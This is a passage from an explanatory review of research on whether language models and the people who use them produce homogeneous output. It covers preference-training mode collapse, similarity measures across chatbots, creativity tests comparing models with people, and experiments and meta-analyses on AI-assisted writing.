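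*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o generated up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request covered 93% and a version of verbalized sampling covered 87%. For Llama 8B, a smaller open model, the plain request covered 92% and verbalized sampling 94%.

More recent evidence also suggests that a model can describe a range of answers that it doesn't give itself. *CogGym* (2026) compares people and AI systems on experiments from cognitive science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same question ten times, its answers clustered tightly. When asked to predict how people's answers would be distributed, it came closer to the real distribution in 91% of the text experiments. The median distance from people's answers was 0.11 for the predictions and 0.29 for the repeated answers.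 Ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

Even if a model can vary its answers on request, people who don't ask for variety still get the default answer, for example when they just type "tell me a joke about coffee".

### Narrowing without biased raters

Preference training can also narrow a model when raters are unbiased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces this to training the model to maximise its average reward. An answer gets a larger update if it earns more than the current average, and also if the model already gives it often.

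Suppose a model writes a rhyming poem 50% of the time, an equally good unrhymed poem 30% of the time and nonsense 20% of the time. Each good poem earns 1 and nonsense earns 0, so the average is 0.8 and both kinds of poem score 0.2 above it. Multiplying that 0.2 by each poem's probability gives an update of 0.10 for the rhyming poem and 0.06 for the unrhymed one. The rhyming poem's lead in probability grows, so its next update is larger still.

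Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable, but their equation implies some limits. As the nonsense disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and neither poem scores much above it, so the drift slows down. If every answer earned the same reward from the start, the equation would predict no drift. The penalty for leaving the starting model also limits the drift, and at the optimum derived earlier, two equally rewarded answers keep their starting odds relative to each other. The problem should therefore be worst when developers use a very weak penalty or none.

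### What happens in actual models

The formulas predict that preference training narrows a model more than ordinary training on text. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) tested this with book reviews. The researchers took ten human reviews of each of 742 books from the website Goodreads, generated up to ten reviews of each book with each model, and used a classifier to label every review positive or negative.

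Human reviews had an average positivity above 95% for only 2.8% of the books. The share was 5.9% for Llama 2, a model trained only to predict text, and 44.7% for Vicuna, which other developers built from Llama 2 by training it to imitate example responses. It was 82.1% for Llama 2's chat version, which also had preference training. When Wu and colleagues used a simple prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 exceeded the 95% threshold for every book, so a reader choosing between two novels would learn very little from their reviews.

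The plain text predictor stays close to people, so text prediction alone is unlikely to cause the uniform praise. The comparison between the two later versions is less clear, because their developers used different data as well as different methods. All these models are also several generations old.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Asking the chat version of Llama 2 to write as a particular person reduced the share from 82.1% to 58.1%. Raising the temperature to make the wording less predictable soon damaged the text. At the highest fixed temperature tested with the simple prompt, only about half of that model's reviews were readable enough to use.

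Wu and colleagues also compared human solutions to 100 easy programming problems with solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models' programs used a narrower range of algorithms, but they were more than twice as likely to be correct and generally ran faster. Some of the lost variety therefore consisted of bad programs. But correct solutions also became more alike, and many companies using the same code may share the same security flaws.

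Other results are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which preference training reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference to the variety of responses to general instructions. It also cites research showing that some model families lose most of their variety before preference training, while learning to imitate example responses.

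Their own experiments show that such imitation can leave a model either too narrow or too varied. They measured how often two independent answers from a model match and divided this by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one was more varied than the human solutions. Training on more human answers moved the typical ratios towards 1 in both cases, whether they started above or below it.

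This counts against the idea that language models are narrow by nature. It doesn't contradict the preference-training formula, because the models in these experiments learned to match a range of human answers, with no extra reward for the most popular one. Skobelev and colleagues note that more preference data doesn't remove the narrowing caused by preference training. More ratings would make the estimate of the 60–40 split more accurate, but the formula would still turn it into 98–2.

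### Training for variety and what it costs

In the standard method, β has two jobs. It keeps the model close to its starting point, and it also limits how far the model can concentrate on a few answers. Slocum and colleagues separate these with a second setting, here called d, that directly rewards variety. The odds become

new odds of A = (starting odds of A)^(β/d) × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/d)

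When d equals β, this is the standard method. When d is 1, it reproduces the raters' split if the starting odds are equal. The table shows what this does to two kinds of minority answer, with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds:

| d | Answer that 40% of raters prefer | Answer that 5% of raters prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 1.7% | Almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.00004% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 40% | 5% |

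A high d is an improvement if the 40% are people who like unrhymed poems, but if the 5% are raters who clicked the wrong button, it makes the model give a bad answer one time in twenty. Slocum and colleagues found that a middle setting worked best, because quality began to fall when they pushed variety too far.

They tested the method on a small open model that wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After standard training, the model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature produced other names but also broken words and stray computer code. With d at twice β, the stories varied much more and remained mostly readable. The more varied model was also more likely to find a correct answer to difficult mathematics problems when given many attempts, since a model that always tries the most popular approach will keep failing when that approach doesn't work.

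Xiao and colleagues aim for an exact match between the model's answers and the preferences in the reward model. In tests on two older models, their method reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% compared with standard training. They had to restrict the reward for variety to responses that resemble natural language, because there are far more ways to write gibberish than to write sentences. Even a model that matched those preferences perfectly would reproduce any errors in the reward model.

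Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often the answer appears in a batch, to stop common answers from reinforcing themselves. In their test on a grid with four equally good regions, standard training settled on one region, while the corrected version found all four. The correction requires a way to decide when two outputs count as the same answer, which is simple for squares on a grid but much harder for essays or advice.

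*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes several other ways to keep a model's answers varied. One keeps rare responses in the training data if they are also good, another gives unusual answers more weight, and a third adds rewards for novelty and surprise. Without a reliable judgement of quality, these methods will reward answers just for being strange.

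Wu and colleagues warn that restoring the full range of human writing could also bring back toxic or dangerous material that developers had trained out. A chatbot also has to answer requests that need different values of d, such as a high one for a poem and a low one for a question about a drug dose.

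## Whether different chatbots give the same answers

Preference training can make each model's answers less varied and still leave variety across models, if the models come to favour different answers. For example, one company's chatbot might always rhyme its birthday poems while another's never does. To find out whether this happens, researchers send the same open-ended requests to many models and measure how similar the replies are.

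### Fifty replies from each model

The best-known test of this kind comes from Jiang and colleagues. They found about 26,000 requests with many acceptable answers in a public collection of real conversations with GPT-4. They then sent 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies to each request from each model.

When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average cosine similarity among its replies was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and self-help, two models both returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Two descriptions of a collection of iPhone cases, from different models, also shared whole phrases.

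In the most striking example from Jiang and colleagues, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The researchers plotted the 1,250 replies and reported just two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### One river and a long tail

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time example with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They used a language model to identify what each of the 750 replies compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors. Many other images, such as glaciers, candles and calligraphers, appeared less often. In 2,150 replies that Jiang and colleagues shared from their own study,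 the shares were 90.2% for the river and 3.3% for weaving.

The two clusters were therefore one dominant image and a tail of less common ones. This corrects the original description but hardly suggests that the models are more inventive. Much of the tail comes from replies that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared in a reply that settled on one. Of the 617 replies that settled on one, 85% used the river. Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other eleven topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, food and the internet.

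Their more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity between replies to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. Almost any two sensible replies to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The lowest average that Jiang and colleagues reported between two models, 0.71, is therefore about what one would expect if the models had given different answers.

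Some of the effect remains. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. The stricter baseline may also be a little too strict, because all its replies came from models and any style that models share would raise it. Single models also still repeat themselves. The 15 models had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, so later releases had not obviously fixed the problem.

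We can't tell from either study whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and if a thousand people were asked for a metaphor for time, hundreds might well choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies to three requests, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

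For another of the original measures, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar replies to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. If each model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote a reply, they would come from about 22. Eight lies between the two, but here too nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 independent human writers.

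Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a month after the critique. They now say the time metaphors form "two visually prominent regions", acknowledge that unrelated requests are "not a matched baseline", and present changes to training as one part of a broader response. They still report in the abstract that different models produce "strikingly similar outputs". That is a fair description of the answers comparing time to a river, but the similarity scores alone don't establish it.

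### Asking for a less obvious answer

The original paper concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, because the sampling method left most of the sameness in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the method had never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They tested the easiest one, rewording the request.

The plain prompt was "Write a metaphor about" followed by one of the twelve topics. Five other versions asked for a creative metaphor, an original one that avoided clichés, one inspired by an unexpected domain, one that a poet known for startling imagery would write, or one different from what most language models would write. Each of the 15 models answered every version 50 times.

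All five alternatives raised the effective rank, which roughly counts the independent directions in which a set of embeddings spreads out. The poet version had the largest effect, raising the rank from 17 to 29 for a typical model and from 44 to 120 for all the models together. Text length can distort such measures, but the rank rose both for versions that produced shorter replies and for those that produced much longer ones.

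It is less clear that the replies contained more ideas. A language model sorted them by their central idea, and under the strongest rewordings the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies it could classify. But the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good, and a metaphor for friendship may be startling because it makes no sense.

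As with verbalized sampling, someone has to ask for the variety, but a company could do this for users by adding an instruction to every creative request before the model receives it.

### Models compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, gave 22 models and 102 online participants three standard tests of verbal creativity. One is to list unusual uses for an object such as a fork or a pair of pants. Another is to start from a given word, such as "snow", and write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The last is to name ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible.

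The main comparison in the preprint *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) used seven models, each from a different developer, because shared training data alone might make models from the same developer alike. The table gives the preprint's figures for the average distance between two respondents' answers, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The effect size is the gap between models and people in standard deviations.

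| Task | Models | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

An effect size of 0.8 is already large by convention. Individually, the models scored slightly higher than people for originality on the uses and the nouns, and slightly lower on the chains.

Part of the gap on the uses task comes from the form of the answers. The original instructions led models to write longer phrases than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the instructions until the lengths roughly matched. When they kept only the one-word uses, the distances became 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, and the effect size halved to 1.1. Phrasing can't affect the noun task, because everyone gives ten single words. The gap is smallest there, but still large. *Divergent creativity in humans and large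 language models* found that GPT-4-turbo included the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists on this task.

Telling the models to be creative helped more than Wenger and Kenett suggest in their summary. When the models were told to be as novel and bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score, the distance on the uses task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two fifths of the gap with people. Even an instruction to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" raised it, to 0.492, so some of the improvement may come simply from giving the models an unusual instruction. Raising the temperature also made the answers more varied, but they soon turned into gibberish, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*.

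On this test, switching to another company's chatbot made hardly more difference than switching between versions of Meta's Llama. Five versions of Llama had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different companies. Raghavan's advice to switch tools was based on a comparison with rewording the prompt, and on word games with small models.

The human baseline looks sound. Some of the online participants may have used chatbots, but that would have made people's answers look more alike, and volunteers who took the same tests before chatbots were common gave similarly varied answers. The model sample is weaker because seven models make only 21 pairs for each object or starting word, and the models date from 2024 (including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3). All the tasks are verbal, so the results may not apply to drawing or music.

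Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether one model could match the diversity of a group of people if it was given details about each of them. They had native and non-native speakers of English write creative metaphors, then told each of three models to answer as each of these people, giving details such as age, education and first language. The best of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 75% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. Having the simulated non-native speakers write in their own languages first increased diversity, but not to the human level. At the highest temperature, GPT-4o mini's answers were more varied than those of the other simulations, but about one word in seven was meaningless. Describing a person to a model evidently isn't enough for it to reproduce what makes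 that person's metaphors different.

### Positions in public debates

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared models' arguments with people's on a range of questions, including ones with political consequences, such as those about prisons and surrogacy. The human arguments came from two American publications, with 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in *Boston Review*. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, answered the same questions.

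Kim and colleagues avoided embeddings. A language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether it substantially overlapped with others in the same debate. On a sample of pairs, its judgements on this point matched those of two human annotators 93% of the time. An argument counts as unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Larger groups contain more chances for overlap, so the researchers calculated the share that would be unique in samples of equal size:

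share unique = average of C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

In this formula, n is the number of arguments in the group, d is how many of the others overlap with a given argument, m is the sample size, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose nine people write and two of them make the same argument. If a sample of five includes one of the two, the chance that it leaves out the other is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half. Each of the two counts as half unique and the other seven count fully, so the share is (7 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 9 = 8/9, or 89%.

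In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In *Boston Review* the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences, or the futility of trying to control suburban life.

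This comparison exaggerates the difference in two ways. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which hides any variety within a model. Editors also invited the human writers, rather than sampling the public at random, and an editor putting together a debate has good reason to choose people who disagree.

Another of their tests largely avoids both problems. In 16 of the debates, at least three people had made the same main argument, so the researchers could compare the reasons they gave for it. Of the people's supporting reasons, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People tended to cite a particular case, such as the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, while models cited unnamed research or general principles. Even when a model received a different writer's position, biography and tone each time, only about 18% of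 its reasons were unique.

When asked for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the models gave much more varied arguments. The share of main arguments that were unique ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, and Gemini's share was higher than the people's. A typical model still covered only about half of the arguments that people had made, and all five together covered 74%. Kim and colleagues treat this as a shortfall, but a second panel of five people would also have missed many of these arguments, because each debate had only about five human writers on average and most of their arguments were unique. For the same reason, people may also make arguments that no writer on the panel made.

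Old newspaper debates may have been in the models' training data. In six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, which could not have been in some of the models' training data, 84.0% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments. This gap is narrower than in the newspaper debates, but six forums are too few to determine why.

Kim and colleagues also tested two reward models and four other automatic evaluators on pairs of essays written by two people in the same debate, one making a common argument and the other a unique one. The evaluators favoured the essay with the common argument in 59% to 75% of debates. This fits the explanation that preference training makes answers more alike, although an argument may also be common because it is good.

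### Whether newer models are more alike

Most of these results come from models that many people no longer use. Wenger and Kenett tested models from 2024, and the original study by Jiang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues used 15 models, ranging from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave each model the unusual-uses task and the 100 real requests from Jiang and colleagues, then compared models that different companies had released at around the same time. The average distance between models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest on the uses task, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the real requests. The distance fell in all 1,000 random selections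 of which model represented each company.

The large fall is less certain than it appears. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding, so if newer models write longer lists, their lists may look more alike for that reason alone. They leave tests of response length to later work. They also collected only one reply per model to each request and included few models from the early period. Still, the results make it unlikely that the problem is disappearing by itself as models improve.

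### From a model's reply to a person's choice

These tests are good at showing what a user gets by default, because each model receives the same request in a new conversation, without specific details such as the bakery being in an old fire station. This is close to real use for people who type a short request and take the reply. The evidence suggests that switching chatbots would not change their answers much.

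But the tests measure only the models' replies. A person may reject the river as a cliché, combine it with an idea of their own, or take it as a sign of what to avoid. Any of these would leave people's work more varied than the replies. Their work can also be less varied than the replies. Suppose a chatbot suggests a river, a glacier, a pickpocket, a candle and a calligrapher. Measured with embeddings, this reply would count as varied, but if nearly everybody picks the river, their poems will be as alike as if the chatbot had suggested nothing else.

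## Experiments with people who write and generate ideas with AI

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer a level of AI help and a topic, which was an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence plot summary, which writers could read but not copy and paste.

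The writers could not tell GPT-4 what they wanted. Every click sent the same one-line request for a story about their topic, so they always got a default answer. About 88% asked for at least one idea, and those who were allowed up to five asked for 2.55 on average.

Another 600 people then rated the stories from 1 to 9, without knowing that some writers had been able to use AI. The novelty score combines ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score combines how well it suited its audience, how feasible it would be to turn into a book and how likely a publisher would be to do so. To measure sameness, Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group and scored the similarity from 0 to 100.

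| | No AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Novelty | about 3.8 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Usefulness | about 5.0 | +0.19 | +0.45 |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | baseline | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Readers also found the stories from the five-idea group better written and more enjoyable, though no funnier. Most of the gain went to less creative writers, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Before starting, everyone named ten words as different from one another as possible, the same test that Wenger and Kenett later gave to chatbots. Among people who did badly on it, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which brought them level with the people who did well.

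The stories became more alike because the writers stayed close to what GPT-4 gave them. Assisted stories were about 4 points more similar to the idea the writer had received than unassisted stories were to a randomly chosen idea on the same topic. Giving writers five ideas to choose from improved the stories but hardly made them less alike, presumably because answers to the same request tend to be similar.

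Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. A writer who wants a better story has good reason to ask AI for an idea, but the loss of variety affects readers and publishers. The writers were also poor judges of the benefit, since those who had AI rated their own stories no higher than those who didn't.

### How large the effect is

The unassisted stories spanned only about 8 points on the 100-point scale, so an increase of 0.87 is larger than it sounds. The effect of one AI idea was 0.56 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI-assisted story would be closer to the rest of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted story is to its own about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

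Liu and Shu re-analysed all 293 stories with three other encoders. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, the effect ranged from 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations, smaller than published but in the same direction. The AI-assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer. With DeBERTa, the encoder behind the false result on Reddit, the effect fell to 0.21 after they controlled for length and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

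They then tried the common correction of subtracting the average embedding and rescaling. This reversed the result with every encoder, making the AI-assisted stories appear 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations more varied than the unassisted ones.

A hypothetical map helps to explain why, with the average of all the stories at the centre and distance representing difference. One AI-assisted story lies 0.1 km north of the centre and another 0.1 km east. One unassisted story lies 2 km east and 1 km north, and another 1 km east and 2 km north. The AI-assisted stories are 0.14 km apart and the unassisted ones 1.4 km apart, so the unassisted pair is ten times as varied.

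Cosine similarity, however, depends only on each story's direction from the centre, so the correction discards the distances that distinguished the two pairs. The AI-assisted stories lie at right angles and have a cosine of 0, while the unassisted ones lie in roughly the same direction and have a cosine of 0.8.

Something similar happened with the real stories. Two thirds of them came from writers who could use AI, so the centre of the whole set was close to a typical AI-assisted story. The assisted stories lay near it in all directions, while the unassisted ones tended to lie further out. When Liu and Shu instead measured each story's distance from the centre of its own group, without rescaling, they found the effect again, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. The original finding therefore holds up well, and the reversal came from a flaw in the correction.

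### Essays written with suggestions

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) studied a closer form of collaboration, in which the AI supplies some of the text. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model also trained on human feedback. Pressing tab brought up five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

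The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written without AI. Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much wording the lists for different essays shared. The score was 0.154 for essays written without AI, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant but only about 8%, and the increase with GPT-3 could easily be due to chance. The share of unique key points fell from 79% to 74% with InstructGPT, although these percentages depend on how similar two points must be to count as the same.

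The writers used both models about equally. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and the accepted text made up roughly a third of the finished writing. InstructGPT's five continuations resembled one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's did. One would expect this if preference training makes a model's answers more alike and people carry that similarity into their writing, though the two models may also have differed in other ways.

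Because the software recorded every keystroke, Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' own words from the model's. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied as when they worked alone, and the key points they contributed were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. The sameness came from the suggestions people accepted. This suggests that writers who stop accepting suggestions will again write as differently from one another as they did before. But each essay took only about 15 minutes, and Padmakumar and He acknowledge that repeated use could have other effects.

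### Other experiments and one that points the other way

Several other experiments had similar results. One is the experiment in which nine inventors named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Liu and Shu cite two more, a study of idea generation with 36 participants by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) and a comparison of Indian and American writers by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025). *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which Doshi and Hauser co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that later studies of caption contests and collaborative storytelling also found better individual work but less variety.

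*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) is the main exception and one of the largest experiments. Its 844 volunteers, from 48 countries, contributed 3,414 ideas for unusual uses of a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Before suggesting a use, each person ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many of them came from ChatGPT, with or without an AI label.

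The participants formed chains in which each person's idea became an example for the next people in the same condition. The chain restarted after 20 responses. This let Ashkinaze and colleagues see how a group's ideas developed as people built on one another's work.

When many examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas differed more from one another than in the control condition. The effect was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. The ideas were no more or less creative. With only a few AI examples, the effect was much smaller (0.11) without labels and not detectable with them.

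The control condition explains much of the difference. Ideas there became more alike as each chain went on because people were copying one another, and the examples from ChatGPT interrupted that copying. Doshi and Hauser's control group saw no examples, so its members had nothing to converge on. The two results are therefore compatible. AI reduces variety when it replaces people's separate starting points, but can increase it when people would otherwise have drawn on the same few ideas from one another.

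The experiments also differed in how people encountered the AI's ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw them mixed with human ideas without asking for help, like someone scrolling past AI-written posts. In most of the other experiments, people turned to the AI for help with a task. We can't tell from these studies how much of the difference in results is due to this and how much to the control conditions.

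### Two averages of the research

Two meta-analyses, which each average the results of many studies, give estimates of AI's homogenising effect that look very different. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with and without AI. They describe the effect as small, and their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at 0.334 standard deviations. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.863 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions.

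By the same conversion as before, a figure of 0.334 means that about 59% of the time, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be more like the others in its group than an unassisted piece would be like the others in its own. For 0.863, the share is about 73%. The conversion is rough because some studies measure the similarity of each text, while others measure the similarity of each pair or group.

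The larger figure rests on much less evidence. Only four of the 28 studies Holzner and colleagues reviewed, with 1,017 participants, contributed to the average for diversity. They supplied six results, two of them from Doshi and Hauser's story experiment. The results differed widely, and leaving out one extreme value reduced the average to 0.656. Even with that value included, the margin of error runs from about 0.40 to 1.33, so the true average could be close to the lower estimate.

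The choice of studies probably matters as well. One of the four, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, has 59 participants and is listed with 60 language models. Judging by its title, it compared stories by people with stories by models, rather than studying people who write with AI. Holzner and colleagues included the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues only in their comparison of how creative people and AI are, so their average for diversity leaves out its finding that AI increased diversity.

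De Rooij and Biskjaer also included more recent research, as their search ran to early 2026 and the other ended in May 2025. They covered more kinds of work, including visual art and some before-and-after comparisons of real essays and artworks. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. A specific problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may rely more on the obvious ones that the AI offers.

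The smaller estimate, 0.334, is the better guide because it draws on far more studies. But it averages very different situations, and somebody planning a brainstorming session on bus routes should expect more convergence than that average.

People who work with AI also seem to keep some variety that the AI alone would lose. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas generated by GPT-3 and GPT-4 with people's ideas in five datasets. The AI's ideas were less diverse in all five, with effect sizes from 0.38 to 5.54. Even the smallest is slightly larger than de Rooij and Biskjaer's average for people with AI help. The tasks and measures differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the result would make sense if people reject or change some of what the AI gives them.

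### After the AI is taken away

If people become more alike only because they accept the same suggestions, the effect should end when the suggestions stop. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Qinghan Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 students in China. On the first day, all the students worked without AI. For the next five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. Everyone worked without it again on day 7 and in a follow-up on day 30.

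Each day of the experiment had two tasks. In one, the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, and in the other they proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. The table shows the average cosine similarity between different students' answers to the first task:

| Day | Students who never used ChatGPT | Students given ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
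| 1 (no AI) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2–6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

While the students had ChatGPT, raters judged their ideas more novel and more useful. On day 7 this advantage had largely disappeared, but some of the similarity remained. The gap in similarity was 0.13 during the days with ChatGPT, 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30. On day 30, a count of shared character strings also showed more overlap, at 2.34 compared with 1.45.

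Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives people a temporary boost and leaves a lasting loss of diversity. A lasting loss is possible, because students who had seen ChatGPT's lists for five days may have remembered the kinds of use it suggested, but the evidence is weak. The day-30 result depends on a single object, a sponge. The gap also doubled between day 7 and day 30, which is odd because ChatGPT's influence should fade with time. The choice of object could explain the increase, as could the students' use of ChatGPT in those weeks, which the researchers did not control.

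The similarity scores are also not independent of one another, because each student's ideas are compared with those of many other students. Liu and colleagues describe no adjustment for this, so their very low p-value is hard to trust. They also write that the groups did not differ in novelty on day 30, but one of their tables lists a significant difference.

Dolan, de Rooij and Biskjaer found a similar carry-over in the few studies that gave people a new task after they had used AI, and they call this evidence preliminary. The carry-over doesn't necessarily contradict Padmakumar and He, whose writers kept their own phrasing during a single session. Five days of practice could change which ideas come to mind even if a quarter of an hour does not. Settling this would take a larger experiment with several objects and a record of what participants did between sessions.

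### What short tasks with older models leave open

Nearly all of these experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are several generations old. As Patel and colleagues point out, such studies are snapshots of particular models. Newer models might follow a user's context more closely and produce more distinctive work, or people might accept more of their text unchanged because it is better written.

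An eight-sentence story also gives writers little room to move away from their starting idea. Doshi and Hauser suggest that the effect could be weaker in longer stories, where a three-sentence plot guides less of the work. Writers in the experiment could not revise the request or reply to GPT-4, as real users can. In the model by Castro and colleagues, people who describe what they want get more varied results, so the experiment may overstate how similar AI makes people's stories. It may also understate the similarity, because real users can ask the AI to write the whole story.

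The participants also had little reason to produce distinctive work, since they did not compete with one another or earn more for an idea that no one else had. Raghavan's theory predicts less convergence when people have these incentives, and Doshi and Hauser propose testing it by rewarding writers for novelty. Most participants were students, online volunteers or members of the public, so the results may not apply to professional novelists or designers.

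Finally, the experiments usually compare a group in which everybody can use AI with one in which nobody can. In a group where 40% of people use it, only 16% of pairs consist of two users. If AI makes users' work more like other users' work but not more like non-users' work, average similarity in such a group will rise by much less than in the experiments. De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that small effects could become important because so many people use AI. That is plausible, but average similarity depends on the share of people who use AI, not their number.

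### Ways of working that keep variety

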